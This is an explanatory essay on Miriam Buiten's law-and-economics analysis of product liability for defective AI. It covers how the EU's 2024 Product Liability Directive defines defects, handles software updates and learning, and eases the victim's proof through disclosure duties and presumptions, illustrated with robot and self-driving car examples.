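# Miriam Buiten's law-and-economics analysis of product liability for defective AI

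## What problem does Buiten's paper address?

Product liability is the legal duty of a producer to compensate people harmed by a defective product. Lawmakers built it around goods like kettles and cars, which the producer designs and makes and the buyer operates. AI systems that act with some autonomy blur that division. If a self-driving car hits a cyclist, the design may be to blame, or the person behind the wheel may have failed to watch the road. If a doctor follows a wrong recommendation from a diagnostic system, the error began in the software but a human acted on it. In both cases, the producer (the system's developer) did not program every response in advance, and the user (the person or firm operating the system) did not have full control. The problem is deciding who should bear the cost of the injury.

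Miriam Buiten, professor of law and economics at the University of St.Gallen in Switzerland, approaches liability for AI through the legal concept of a defect. Her paper, "Product liability for defective AI", appeared in the *European Journal of Law and Economics* in February 2024. In the working-paper version, Buiten (2023) writes that courts have to decide how often an autonomous system may fail and how closely its users must monitor it.

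### The concept economists skipped

Economists who study accidents usually compare two rules. Under strict liability, a producer pays for the harm its product causes whether or not it was careless. Under negligence, it pays only if it took less care than the law requires. Product liability in Europe and the United States fits neither description well. In Europe, an injured person does not have to show that the producer was careless, but the product that caused the injury must have been defective.

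Buiten argues that product liability comes close to strict liability if courts find defects readily, but works like negligence, or in practice like no liability at all, if a defect is hard to prove. She found that economists had written about accidents involving robots and self-driving cars, and had pointed out the drawbacks of both strict liability and negligence, but had paid little attention to what counts as a defect. Legal scholars had come closer to that question. Mark Geistfeld, Gerhard Wagner and Ruth Janal had each discussed judging an AI system by its average performance instead of by the failure of a single unit. Buiten asks whether that standard would be efficient, meaning that it would lead producers and users to take the right amount of care.

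The paper also revises a claim from Buiten's earlier work. Buiten, de Streel and Peitz (2022) wrote in *The Law and Economics of AI Liability* that autonomous systems tend to shift control from users to producers, which may justify shifting responsibility too. By 2024 she was more cautious, arguing that users lose control but producers do not necessarily gain it, because a system that works partly by rules nobody programmed can respond in ways its developer did not foresee. This complicates her argument, since she wants liability to follow control over the risk and awareness of it. Where neither side has full control, she would have them share responsibility, with producers responsible for development and testing and users for monitoring and proper use.

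### What liability is for

Liability is meant to compensate victims, but economists also see it as a way to influence behaviour before anyone gets hurt. They aim to minimise the sum of precaution costs and expected harm (the probability of an accident multiplied by the damage it does). This differs from minimising the number of accidents, because safety also costs money.

Suppose a household robot can cause an accident costing €1 million. Buiten has no formal model, so the figures here are illustrative and not hers. With ordinary testing, the probability of that accident is 1 in 10,000 per robot, so the expected harm is €100. Extra testing would cost €40 per robot and cut the probability to 1 in 20,000, which lowers the expected harm to €50. The total cost to society would fall from €100 to €90 per robot (€40 of testing plus €50 of remaining harm), so the extra testing is worth doing, though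 only by €10.

If the person at risk is a bystander, the producer won't take the precaution without some outside pressure, because neither the producer nor the buyer pays for the injury. Economists call this an externality, a cost that falls on someone outside the transaction. Even a perfectly informed buyer has no selfish reason to pay €40 extra to protect a stranger. Liability makes the producer pay for the injury.

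The case for liability is less obvious when the harm falls on customers, because the market might deal with it. A buyer who knows the risk exactly adds €100 of expected harm to the price of the robot without extra testing, but only €50 to the price of the tested robot. The tested robot's price is €40 higher, so it is €10 cheaper for her overall, and producers who skip the testing lose sales. Steven Shavell showed in 1980 that when customers judge the risk correctly, producers have reason to take efficient care even without liability. Negligence and strict liability lead to the same level of care. Since lawsuits are expensive, there would be little reason to let customers sue if they always judged the risk correctly.

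When buyers cannot see the risk, they compare only prices. The untested robot is €40 cheaper, and a producer who pays for testing gets nothing back, so without liability producers skip it. The table shows what the producer of each robot faces under the three rules. It assumes that competition keeps prices at cost, that courts would treat skipping the extra testing as careless, and that every victim sues and recovers in full.

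| Rule | Producer's cost without extra testing | Producer's cost with extra testing | What the producer does | Price above production cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | €0 | €40 | Skips the testing | €0 |
| Negligence | €100 | €40 | Tests | €40 |
| Strict liability | €100 | €90 | Tests | €90 |

The last assumption is a strong one. If only a third of victims won their cases, expected liability without testing would drop to about €33, and the producer would save money by skipping the test under either rule. This is why the rules on proof matter so much for AI.

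Buiten expects buyers to judge the risks of AI products badly, though she presents this as plausible rather than measured. People can judge the risks of simple products such as hammers and scissors, but they struggle with complicated ones such as cars, drugs and machines, and AI products are complicated. Many customers will also be buying an AI product for the first time. Buyers may underestimate or overestimate a risk, and those who overestimate it will buy too little of a useful product.

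William Landes and Richard Posner explained in 1985 why contracts are unlikely to solve the problem. Accidents are improbable and disclaimers are tedious to read, so studying them isn't worth a customer's time. Producers then have no reason to compete by offering to cover injuries, so all of them, careful or careless, disclaim liability.

### Care, and how much gets used

If both producer and user can prevent an accident, economists want liability to fall on the least cost avoider, the party that can prevent it most cheaply. Landes and Posner's example is the car tyre. A manufacturer could in theory spend a fortune trying to make tyres that never wear out, but drivers can replace worn ones far more cheaply. In the robot example, if the owner could halve the risk with €10 worth of supervision, the €40 test would be the wrong precaution to encourage. The economic reason for requiring a defect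 is that users would have less reason to be careful if producers paid for every injury.

Some risk remains even when everyone is careful, so total harm also depends on the activity level, which is how much of a product people buy and use. In the last column of the table, the tested robot sells for €40 above its production cost under negligence, because the producer has met the required standard and owes nothing for the remaining €50 of expected harm. Somebody who values the robot at €60 above production cost, and does not see the risk, will buy it. The robot costs society €90 above production cost, so the purchase is a €30 loss. Under strict liability the price includes the remaining harm, and this person does not buy the robot.

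That is an argument for strict liability, but an owner who expects full compensation for any injury has no reason to run the robot for fewer hours. Tim Friehe and colleagues found in 2022 that negligence can be the better rule when buyers are imperfectly informed and harm to third parties is large compared with harm to buyers, because strict liability then makes producers sell too little. Buiten uses this literature to identify the factors that should decide between the rules, above all who can reduce the risk and who knows about it, rather than to rank the rules universally. She argues that the definition of a defect should follow these factors.

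### The law she was writing about

European product liability law dates from a 1985 directive that made producers liable for defective products regardless of fault. The directive covered "movables", which, as Buiten and colleagues noted, lawyers read as tangible goods, so it was unclear whether it covered software. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a replacement, together with a separate AI Liability Directive that it has since withdrawn. According to the University of St.Gallen's *Professor Buiten* page, the 2022 proposals took up many suggestions from a report she had written with Martin Peitz and Alexandre de Streel, so she had a stake in the reform she was analysing.

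Buiten's February 2024 paper assesses the 2022 proposal. The final law, the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), followed on 23 October 2024 and differs from the proposal in places. It entered into force on 8 December 2024, but it applies only to products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026. The original cutoff was "after 9 December 2026", while the 1985 directive continues to govern products from before 9 December, so a product launched on that day would have fallen under neither directive. A correction of May 2026 closed this gap by moving the new directive's cutoff back a day.

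Under the 2024 Directive, software now counts as a product, whether or not it comes inside a physical device. The main exception is free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A product that a company supplies commercially is covered even if it is free. The Directive calls the producer the "manufacturer", a term that includes anyone who has a product made or sells it under their own name. It also bars producers from contracting out of liability towards injured people, so they cannot rely on the disclaimers that worried Landes and Posner.

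Only natural persons have a right to compensation, so a company cannot claim for its own losses, though an insurer that has taken over an injured person's claim can. The Directive limits the damage that counts to a closed list:

- death and personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm;
- damage to property, except the defective product itself and property that people use exclusively for professional purposes;
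- destruction or corruption of data that people do not use for professional purposes.

Treating property and data differently produces some odd results. If defective software ruins a laptop that its owner uses both at home and for work, the owner can claim compensation for the laptop but not for the client files on it.

Financial losses count when they result from damage on the list, such as wages lost after an injury, but the Directive doesn't cover pure economic loss, which is money lost without any such damage. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), a company that sells an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on a customer's behalf) under its own brand is liable without fault for harm to people, but not for money the agent loses. In the robot example, if the €1 million were a customer's savings lost in bad trades, the producer's expected liability under the Directive would be zero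 with or without the extra testing. Any incentive to test would have to come from contract law, other national rules or the producer's reputation.

### How far the member states have got

Each EU member state has to write the Product Liability Directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and many were running late. The law firm Reed Smith surveyed all 27 in the late summer of 2026, and its *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) listed Hungary, Lithuania and Croatia as finished. Another twelve had draft legislation, seven had taken first steps without publishing a draft, and five (Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain) showed no public sign of progress.

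Germany has since joined the countries that are ready. Its parliament passed the new law on 8 October 2026 and the official gazette published it on 27 October, according to Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*. Austria had only a ministry draft. The consultation on it closed on 12 November, and by 4 December, five days before the deadline, the government had not put a bill before parliament. Austria's existing product liability act dates from 1988.

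The national laws will not be identical either. The Directive generally forbids member states to be stricter or more lenient than its text, but it leaves them some choices, including whether to keep the development risk defence. This defence frees a producer who proves that nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. In *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules*, a survey of national bills and laws updated in August 2026, Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues (2025) at the law firm Covington found that most of the countries they covered, including Germany, were keeping the defence, while Finland's draft left it out. This could matter a good deal for AI, which is distinctive partly because its behaviour is hard to foresee. A producer selling the same robot in both countries could be liable in Finland but not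 in Germany for a defect that nobody could have discovered.

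## When should an AI system count as defective?

Buiten argues that whether an AI system counts as defective should depend on who could have reduced the risk and who knew about it. A producer should pay for a danger that it could control and the user could not see, while users should bear the cost of dangers that they understood and could have avoided. Their ability to prevent harm differs greatly between a loose wire, a poor design and a worn-out wheel, so she argues that the standard should vary with the source of the danger.

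### Seven sources of harm

Buiten distinguishes seven ways in which a product can cause harm. The robot examples in the table are illustrative and not hers.

| Source of harm | Example | Producer's liability | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing flaw | One robot leaves the factory with a loose wire | Strict | Only the producer can improve inspection |
| Inherent risk that is hard to see | Even a well-designed robot occasionally misjudges a distance | Strict | The price then reflects the risk, and people buy fewer |
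| Design defect | Every robot's arm is stronger than its tasks require | Close to negligence | Users keep a reason to be careful |
| Obvious inherent risk | The robot has a cutting blade | None | Buyers can see the danger and avoid it |
| Occasional minor accident | Someone stubs a toe on the robot | None | No safer product is available |
| Wear and tear | The wheels lose their grip | None | The owner can replace them cheaply |
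| Misuse | The owner uses the robot to hoist a piano | None, unless the producer could foresee the misuse and prevent it cheaply | The user controls the risk |

The contrast between manufacturing flaws and design defects matters most for AI. Buiten favors strict liability for manufacturing flaws, including those in components from suppliers, which for an AI product can include algorithms and data. Buyers cannot inspect a robot's wiring, and strict liability gives even a producer that took every reasonable precaution in the factory a reason to look for better methods of inspection. How dangerous a design is, however, often depends on how people use the product. Drivers can slow down more easily than carmakers can build a car that is safe at any speed, so Buiten wants producers to be liable for a design only if they passed up an improvement that was worth its cost.

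Excusing producers from liability for obvious dangers makes sense when the buyer is the one at risk, but a bystander never chose to be near the product. Buiten cites Hay and Spier (2005), who found that gun owners should pay for harm to others, provided they can afford it.

American law already resembles this scheme. Producers are liable for manufacturing defects, where a product departs from its intended design, however careful they were. For design defects, most US courts use the risk-utility test, under which a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced the risk at acceptable cost. EU law applies a single consumer-expectation test to all defects, under which a product is defective if it lacks the safety people are entitled to expect. Some national laws and courts in Europe still distinguish manufacturing defects from design defects, as American law does.

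### Why AI strains the scheme

Buiten's rule is easiest to apply when either the user or the producer clearly controls the risk. She argues that with autonomous systems, users lose control without producers fully gaining it. Gerhard Wagner, a law professor in Berlin, takes a simpler view in *Next Generation EU Product Liability* (2024). He argues that a self-driving car turns the driver into a passenger, so control shifts to the manufacturer and liability should shift with it.

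Wagner and Buiten partly mean different things by control. Wagner means the power to choose a system's safety features and general behaviour, which the producer has, while Buiten means the ability to foresee and prevent a particular action, which the producer may lack. Wagner's sense seems more useful for setting incentives, because a producer that cannot predict a given crash can still decide how much testing to do. Buiten accepts this point, since she wants liability to encourage more testing before release and upgrades afterwards. But she would also leave some responsibility with the users of highly autonomous systems, because they chose to use the system and benefit from it, even though they may have nothing to monitor.

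AI also changes which defects are common. Copying software produces few errors, so copies rarely differ. When an AI system fails, the cause is more likely to be its training data, its algorithm or a rare situation its developers did not consider, and every copy shares the problem. Buiten concludes that AI failures will mostly be design defects. She reasons from how developers build software and has no count of actual failures, but Wagner observes that quality control has already made manufacturing defects rare in products generally. In the United States, this means AI producers will more often face a standard close to negligence, and victims will have more to prove.

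In *Liability for AI Agents* (2025), Maarten Herbosch, a law professor at KU Leuven, thinks that some of these failures belong in the stricter category of manufacturing defects. The classification depends on what counts as the product. If the product includes the training process, the data are part of the design. If it is only the finished set of parameters that turn inputs into outputs, training resembles manufacturing and the data resemble a component. Inadequate data would then be a manufacturing defect. The producer would be liable however carefully it had assembled the data, and the victim would not have to show that a better design was available.

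Buiten's own paper contains an economic argument for treating flawed training data as a manufacturing defect. Under negligence, producers have little reason to take precautions that a court cannot observe, whereas strict liability rewards those too. This matters for training data because outsiders can rarely observe how well a company checked it. But the classification suits some data problems better than others. If contractors label pictures of lorries as bridges, the result departs from what the developer intended. If the developer saves money by collecting few pictures of lorries, the system is exactly as intended, and the fault looks like a design defect. Herbosch acknowledges that no established case law treats training data as a manufacturing defect and that AI errors have other causes as well.

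Mark Geistfeld worries that American law may already be too strict. Makers design an airbag to inflate when certain physical triggers occur, so an airbag that does this has not malfunctioned, even if the passenger is still hurt. Developers of AI systems often specify an outcome instead, such as "do not crash". Every crash then departs from the intended design and counts as a malfunction, so the producer is strictly liable even if it could not have avoided the failure. In 2026, Geistfeld called this a "perfection tax" because it penalises measures that reduce harm.

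He would count a system as defective if it behaved more dangerously than consumers would expect after an adequate warning. Producers would be liable for performance below that standard even if they had been careful, but not for every accident. Courts could also avoid the perfection tax by treating the trained system, rather than the goal its developers gave it, as the design. Courts would then be back to what Buiten categorizes as design defects, and would still need a way to test for them.

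### Two tests applied to one car

A driver-assistance system can be safer than human drivers on average but sometimes fail where a human would not. Buiten's example is a 2016 accident in which a Tesla on Autopilot did not detect the white side of a lorry's trailer against a bright sky. In an illustrative calculation, a human driver causes €2,000 of expected harm over a car's lifetime and the system causes €1,200. Of that €1,200, €150 comes from crashes like the one with the trailer, which an additional sensor would prevent.

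Under the risk-utility test, leaving out the sensor points to a defect if the sensor costs €100, which is less than the harm it prevents, but not if it costs €200. The victim must also show that the omission left the car "not reasonably safe". Herbosch expects this vague requirement to be difficult to meet when the system is complex and opaque.

Under the consumer-expectation test, the victim would argue that anyone may expect a car to detect a lorry. The producer would reply that its system is safer than the human drivers it replaces. According to Buiten, that reply is not decisive in EU law, because courts have previously accepted that people could reasonably expect a product to be safer than it statistically was. The court could find the car defective regardless of the sensor's cost.

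A third approach, which compares the system's average performance with that of humans, is more favourable to the producer. Izquierdo Grau (2026) reports in *Manufacturer's liability for continuous product learning* that Spanish scholars disagree on this: one would ask whether the technology substantially reduces risk compared with a person doing the same task, while others would ask whether the manufacturer had a reasonable alternative. In the example, the car passes the human benchmark even when the sensor costs €100. A producer whose cars already outperformed human drivers would have no reason to add the sensor, although adding it would save €50 per car. Average performance is therefore too lenient a standard for efficient care unless the system is compared with the best affordable design.

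Buiten proposes a risk-utility test based on the design of the AI system, partly because people's expectations of AI may be wrong. Under a test based on expectations, the standard would depend on public trust rather than risk. Producers would face a low standard if the public distrusts a new technology, and a higher standard than for the products it replaces if the public trusts it too much. AI also makes unfamiliar mistakes. Medical systems, for instance, tend to raise more false alarms than doctors but miss fewer cases, so it is hard to say what a patient should expect.

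The risk-utility test lets a court examine what the producer did, including its testing, how the components interact and how serious an error would be. It also fits Buiten's control-and-awareness rule. The factors US courts commonly consider include whether the producer could remove the danger without spoiling the product, whether the user could avoid it, and how widely people know about it.

The test has its own drawbacks. Producers who are unsure how much design effort courts will demand may do too much or too little. The test may also discourage companies from investigating safer algorithms, because the research could produce evidence that a safer design was possible. Courts would also have to decide which rare situations a developer should have tested. Herbosch notes that some writers consider extra testing cheap compared with the harm at stake, while others doubt that anyone could identify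 all the relevant crash scenarios in advance.

Buiten also admits that there may be no reasonable alternative design, in which case the victim loses. If the danger is unacceptable, she looks to regulation or a ban. Strict liability may be another solution. Under her list of seven sources, a danger that nobody can design away and that users cannot easily see is a hidden inherent risk, for which she recommends strict liability. If the sensor costs €200, strict liability would not make the producer install it, because paying €150 in compensation is cheaper. It would add €150 to the price of the car, so that buyers take the risk into account. But some of them would then keep driving themselves, which is more dangerous.

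### What the 2024 Directive adopted

Buiten regretted that the 2022 proposal kept the consumer-expectation test without settling whether courts may weigh risks against benefits. The final law, the European Union's 2024 Directive, doesn't settle this either. Article 7 keeps the test and adds that a product is also defective if it falls short of the safety "required under Union or national law". The expectation test is at least objective, since Recital 30, an explanatory paragraph in the Council of the European Union's text, refers to the expectations of the public at large, not those of any particular person.

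According to the European Law Institute's *Liability for Defective Software Under the New EU Product Liability Regime* (2026), a study by an independent body of legal scholars and practitioners, the weighing of risks and benefits will remain disputed until the EU's Court of Justice decides. Wagner thinks courts cannot avoid it, because nobody is entitled to maximum safety and a court cannot choose a lower level without asking what more safety would cost. Germany's highest civil court has used this risk-utility test for design defects, and the English High Court leaned towards it before Brexit. France's highest court has refused to weigh risks against benefits, though its rulings concerned medicines.

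The institute reads Article 7 as also allowing a court to judge software by its behaviour alone. A victim could then win even if no alternative design existed, which Buiten's preferred test would not allow. The institute advises caution, because software errors are constant and largely unavoidable, and an accident does not by itself prove a defect. National courts will have to decide, for example, whether the public may expect an app that assesses skin lesions never to be wrong.

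The reference to legally required safety, which the 1985 directive's definition lacked, comes closer to Buiten's advice. She wanted courts to rely more on regulatory and certification standards, because regulators can weigh costs and benefits before an accident happens. Wagner doubts that the new words change anything. He is right that they do not cover every legal breach. A car that violates emission limits, for example, is not defective for the purposes of a traffic accident. But his conclusion seems too strong for safety rules. A product that lacks the safety required by law is defective under the new wording, even if the public expected less.

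Article 7 also requires courts to consider a product's ability to keep learning after sale. Buiten had warned that this factor could either extend or limit liability, depending on how learning affects what people may expect. Recital 32 supports extending it, stating that a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the resulting harm. Izquierdo Grau would apply this factor only to systems that actually keep learning. He equates these with generative AI, which is misleading because many generative models do not change until their developer updates them.

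The Directive follows Buiten's idea of control most closely in its rules on timing. Courts normally assess a product as it was when it reached the market, but if the manufacturer keeps control, they assess it as it was when that control ended. A manufacturer that can supply software updates has control. Manufacturers can usually escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the sale, but not if it was caused by software within their control or by the lack of an update needed for safety.

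Wagner calls this an implied duty to provide updates, even though, according to recital 51, the Directive imposes no such duty. Customers cannot use the Directive to demand an update, but a producer that withholds one may have to pay for the resulting injuries. Releasing a better version does not by itself make the old one defective. Liability normally ends ten years after the product reaches the market. Izquierdo Grau finds that limit ill-suited to products that keep changing. However, under recital 40, continued learning can count as a substantial modification, which starts a new ten-year period.

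The development risk defence, which covers defects that nobody could have discovered, now takes this longer period of control into account. Under recital 52, the benchmark is the most advanced knowledge accessible while the product was within the manufacturer's control, not what that manufacturer knew. If researchers discover a flaw two years after launch and the manufacturer can still send updates, the manufacturer should not be able to rely on what was known at launch. The defence may also offer little protection when a system behaves unpredictably. A manufacturer may be unable to foresee a particular error, but if the defect is the system's capacity to behave dangerously in unexpected ways, developers already know about it.

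### Over-reliance and warnings

Suppose the driver could have braked before hitting the trailer but was looking at a phone. Buiten would normally hold the user responsible for misuse, but over-reliance on automation is misuse that producers can foresee. People who supervise a machine instead of operating it become inattentive and may not recognise when to take over. In lawsuits that Buiten discusses, plaintiffs argued that Tesla's driving technology was defectively designed because it did not alert an inattentive driver. Under her approach, a court should ask whether better alerts or a clearer interface would have prevented the accident at reasonable cost.

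Marketing can make drivers more likely to trust a system too much. Tesla faced class actions over the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability", which the plaintiffs considered misleading, and Buiten cites studies in which drivers misunderstood such terms. A producer that encourages too much trust is partly responsible for the carelessness that follows. Because Article 7 takes into account how a producer presents its product, an exaggerated name could also raise the level of safety that the public is entitled to expect.

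Producers can also err by demanding more supervision than safety requires. A driver who must constantly watch the road gains no free time from automation, and a doctor who must recheck every result saves little work. Buiten therefore warns against letting producers shift all responsibility to users just because a human can override the system. Herbosch adds that people who see too many warnings start to ignore them, including the important ones.

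Even so, Buiten concludes that users should bear the loss if they were reasonably informed of the risks and failed to take care or follow instructions. Herbosch writes that under US law an adequate warning may protect the developer of an AI system that people perceive as unsafe. The European rule is less favourable to producers, because under recital 31 a warning alone does not make an otherwise defective product safe. The recital also counts lapses of concentration by people using machines as part of foreseeable use.

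That recital arguably fits Buiten's control-and-awareness rule better than her conclusion about informed users does. A warning makes drivers aware of the risk but does not enable them to concentrate for hours on a road where almost nothing happens. If a camera that detects when drivers look away from the road is cheap, the producer is still better placed to prevent the crash.

The Directive leaves some room for her view in Article 13(2), which allows a court to reduce or refuse compensation if the injured person was also at fault. A driver who ignored clear alerts and was hurt might recover only part of the loss, or nothing. But if the same driver hits a cyclist because the system was defective, the driver is a third party to the cyclist's claim, so the producer owes the cyclist full compensation under Article 13(1). National law determines whether the producer can then recover part of the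 money from the driver.

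## What do disclosure duties and presumptions of defect change?

The carmaker owes the cyclist full compensation only if the driving system was defective, and she normally has to prove that it was. She can prove her injury with medical records. To prove the defect, she would need the car's sensor data and the developer's test results, both of which the carmaker holds, and an expert who can interpret them.

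Buiten thinks that how strict product liability is in practice depends on proof. Opaque AI makes defects hard to identify. Buiten adds that despite research on explaining AI decisions, it can be unclear whether a system has failed at all in a particular case. Before the reform, a large proportion of respondents to the public consultation saw the burden of proof as an obstacle, according to the law firm CMS.

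Articles 9 and 10 of the European Union's 2024 Directive address this problem. Article 9 gives the injured person access to the producer's evidence. Article 10 leaves the burden of proof on her but adds several rebuttable presumptions, which are facts the court takes as true unless the other side disproves them.

### The cyclist's lawsuit, step by step

The cyclist first has to present enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible. A police report showing that the system was switched on and the car did not brake would probably be enough. The carmaker must then disclose the relevant evidence at its disposal. Under recital 42 of the European Union's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024), this includes documents the carmaker must create by compiling or classifying what it already has, such as a list of earlier occasions on which the software missed a cyclist. If the carmaker hands over millions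 of lines of sensor readings that she cannot interpret, the court can order it to present the evidence in an understandable form, provided the cost and effort are proportionate.

She can obtain only disclosure that is necessary and proportionate, which rules out unspecific searches through the company's files, and courts have to protect legally privileged material. Courts can order the disclosure of trade secrets but restrict who reads the documents or attends the hearings, or release redacted versions. National law determines how specific her request must be and whether third parties have to disclose anything. If a supplier built the detection software and holds the test results, she may have to sue the supplier as well.

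The court must presume that the car was defective in any of these situations:

- the carmaker fails to disclose the relevant evidence;
- she shows that the car breaches a mandatory safety requirement intended to protect against the risk of the damage she suffered;
- she shows that an obvious malfunction caused the damage during reasonably foreseeable use or under ordinary circumstances.

Buiten approves of the presumption of defect for non-disclosure because the producer has the technical specifications, the data and the experience of developing the system, while users have to rely on manuals and training materials. The presumption is rebuttable, although she writes that a non-disclosing producer's product is "deemed defective". A carmaker that withheld its test results could still try to prove by other means that the car was safe.

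The presumption of defect for obvious malfunctions may help claimants less with AI than it seems to. The standard example, in recital 46, is a glass bottle that explodes, and a self-driving car that accelerates into a wall is similar. But if the car fails to recognise a cyclist at dusk, the carmaker can reply that no system recognises every cyclist and that this one worked as well as anyone could expect. The court would then have to decide how safe the system should have been, which the presumption was supposed to spare the claimant from having to prove.

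A defective car creates liability only if the defect caused the injury. The court presumes that it did if the damage is typical of that kind of defect, and a collision is typical of faulty detection. Under recital 47, courts should judge what is typical mainly from similar cases, but new AI products will have few. If a court presumes a defect because the defendant did not disclose evidence, it may not know what the defect was, and so cannot easily say what damage would be typical of it.

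Even if the carmaker discloses everything, the car meets every safety rule and there is no obvious malfunction, the cyclist can still win under Article 10(4). The court must presume the defect, the causal link or both if she faces excessive difficulties in proving them and shows that they are likely. Recital 48 in the Council of the European Union's text mentions machine learning as a technology that can make a case complex enough to make proof excessively difficult. She must argue that proof is excessively difficult, but she does not have to prove that difficulty or explain how the AI system works.

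The carmaker can rebut any of these presumptions, for instance by showing that the driver had switched the system off, or that the car braked as hard as possible but the cyclist appeared too late.

### What changed after the 2022 proposal

The structure of these rules comes from the proposal that Buiten assessed, but lawmakers altered several details.

| Issue | 2022 proposal | 2024 Directive |
|---|---|---|
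| Evidence held by the claimant | No disclosure duty | The producer can request it if it shows that it needs it |
| Form of the evidence | No rule | The court can require an understandable presentation |
| Obvious malfunction | During normal use or under ordinary circumstances | During reasonably foreseeable use or under ordinary circumstances |
| Reason for excessive difficulties | Technical or scientific complexity | Complexity in particular, but other reasons can count |
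| What the claimant must show in such a case | The product contributed to the damage, and the defect or the causal link is likely | The defect or the causal link is likely |

The change in the last row helps claimants most. The original version required claimants to prove much of what it was meant to presume, because a cyclist who could show that the driving system contributed to the crash would already have come close to proving causation.

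The first row helps producers and addresses Buiten's concern that users may take too little care if courts cannot check how they used and maintained a product. If the injured person is the car's owner, the carmaker can now request evidence that the owner ignored a safety update. Recital 55 treats negligent failure to install an update as a possible reason to reduce the owner's compensation.

### Disagreement over how much victims gain

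The law firm Freshfields considers Article 10(4) remarkably friendly to claimants. The firm expects that courts will skip taking evidence by declaring a case too complex, and warns that the presumptions may reverse the burden of proof in practice. Recital 48 states that the rule should avoid such a reversal. The claimant must still show that a defect is likely, but the Directive does not define "likely". The recital contrasts it with the high degree of probability that national law often requires, so it is unclear whether a 40% chance would be enough.

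There is an economic argument for setting the threshold at just over 50%. *Preponderance of Evidence*, a formal analysis of negligence cases, found that this standard, common in English-speaking countries, gives potential injurers the strongest incentive to take care. The result holds even if the parties have unequal access to evidence and may distort it. If courts read "likely" as "more likely than not", Article 10(4) would help victims and also move countries that now demand near-certainty closer to the standard that best encourages care, at least if the result carries over from negligence to defects.

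Other critics think the relief is too weak. Duffourc and Gerke (2023), whom Buiten cites, argued in *The proposed EU Directives for AI liability leave worrying gaps* that patients may be unable to sue either the manufacturer or the healthcare provider successfully over some injuries from opaque medical AI. They added that the gaps make it hard for manufacturers and providers to predict their liability. In *New product liability in the Age of AI*, de Boiscuillé (2026) called the reform an updated version of an old regime, "only partially adapted" to the evidentiary and economic realities of the digital age.

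A study published by the European Parliament (2025) also criticizes the revised Directive. According to a summary by the law firm DDG, the Directive remains "fundamentally unsuited" to AI because it still relies on the concept of defect. The summary also lists the burden of proof under Article 4 as a shortcoming, but Article 4 is a provision of the 1985 directive, so this criticism does not account for the new presumptions.

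Duffourc and Gerke wrote about the 2022 proposal. The final text should help some of the patients they discuss, because it no longer requires proof that the product contributed to the damage. Their concern remains strong where the difficulty lies in the legal standard rather than the evidence. Suppose a diagnostic system misses a tumour that most doctors would have seen, but misses fewer tumours overall than doctors do. The patient and the manufacturer might agree on the facts and still disagree about whether the system was defective. Disclosing more documents won't settle that, and the patient cannot show that a defect is likely until the court decides what level of safety she was entitled to expect.

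### When presumptions lead to safer products

Helping victims win does not necessarily make producers more careful. The household robot example, whose numbers are again illustrative, shows why. Assume that the robot is defective without the €40 of extra testing and non-defective with it. Let *q* be the probability that victims of a defective robot recover compensation, and *e* the probability that victims of a non-defective robot do.

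Without testing, the expected harm is €100 and the producer expects to pay 100*q*. With testing, the expected harm is €50, so the producer expects to pay 50*e* on top of the €40 for the test. It therefore tests if

100*q* − 50*e* > 40.

| Situation | *q* | *e* | Liability saved by testing | Does the producer test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defects are hard to prove | 0.3 | 0 | €30 | No |
| Presumptions help mainly victims of defective robots | 0.6 | 0.1 | €55 | Yes |
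| Victims recover equally often with or without a defect | 0.6 | 0.6 | €30 | No |
| Almost every victim recovers | 0.9 | 0.9 | €45 | Yes |

In the third row, victims win far more often than in the first, but the producer's incentive to test is the same. The producer now expects to pay €60 instead of €30 if it doesn't test, but it also expects to pay €30 if it does. The fourth row comes close to strict liability, under which the producer pays for accidents whether or not the robot is defective. This encourages testing because fewer accidents mean fewer payments.

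Because testing halves the expected harm, an increase in *e* weakens the incentive to take care half as much as an equal increase in *q* strengthens it. In this example, a presumption encourages care as long as it raises *e* by less than twice as much as *q*. The best presumptions raise *q* and keep *e* low, which requires that producers of safe robots, but not of defective ones, can rebut them.

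By this measure, the presumption for non-disclosure looks good. A producer whose records show that its robot is safe has good reason to disclose them, so refusals should come mostly from producers whose records suggest a defect. Breaches of safety rules also distinguish unsafe products from safe ones, if the rules are sensible. Complexity does not, because a carefully tested AI system is at least as hard for an outsider to understand as a carelessly tested one. To separate safe products from unsafe ones, Article 10(4) therefore relies entirely on the requirement that a defect be likely and on the producer's chance to rebut the presumption.

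The closest formal treatment is *Do presumptions of negligence incentivize optimal precautions?* by Guerra, Luppi and Parisi (2022). Bruce Hay and Kathryn Spier had earlier found that who bears the burden of proof does not affect the level of care if the evidence is always complete and correct. Guerra and colleagues assume that proof sometimes fails. In their model, an injurer takes either the efficient precaution or none, and one side must pay to present evidence about what he did.

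If victims have to prove negligence, the injurer takes care only if victims rarely fail to prove it. In the robot example, leaving aside legal costs, this means that the producer tests only if victims fail less than 60% of the time. The more often they fail, the closer the negligence rule comes to no liability. If the injurer instead has to prove that it was careful, failures of proof bring the rule closer to strict liability. The robot's producer then pays €100 if it skips the test and at most €90 if it tests, even if it can never prove that it tested. It therefore tests however poor the evidence is.

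Guerra and colleagues first derive this result by assuming that careless injurers cannot persuade a court that they were careful. They then relax the assumption and find that a presumption of negligence still increases care if false evidence is less common than missing evidence. If careless injurers can easily mislead the court, the presumption may in effect leave them with no liability. This is a real danger with AI, because producers design the tests and keep the logs they would use to defend themselves. Cross-examination and opposing experts reduce the danger, but the victim's expert needs to see the underlying data, so the disclosure duty in Article 9 also matters when a producer tries to rebut the presumption.

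The model deals with negligence rather than defects, but the paper presenting it mentions defective products as a case in which victims are likely to have trouble with proof. In the earlier *Presumption of Negligence* (2015), Guerra, Luppi and Parisi proposed placing the burden of proof on the "best discovery-bearer". One criterion is which party can invest most effectively in evidence technology. For AI, that is usually the producer, who can build in a recorder. They also prefer not to burden the party that already bears the loss when nobody is liable, which under the Directive is the victim of a non-defective product. A further criterion, which party's care depends less on errors in the evidence, is harder to apply to AI.

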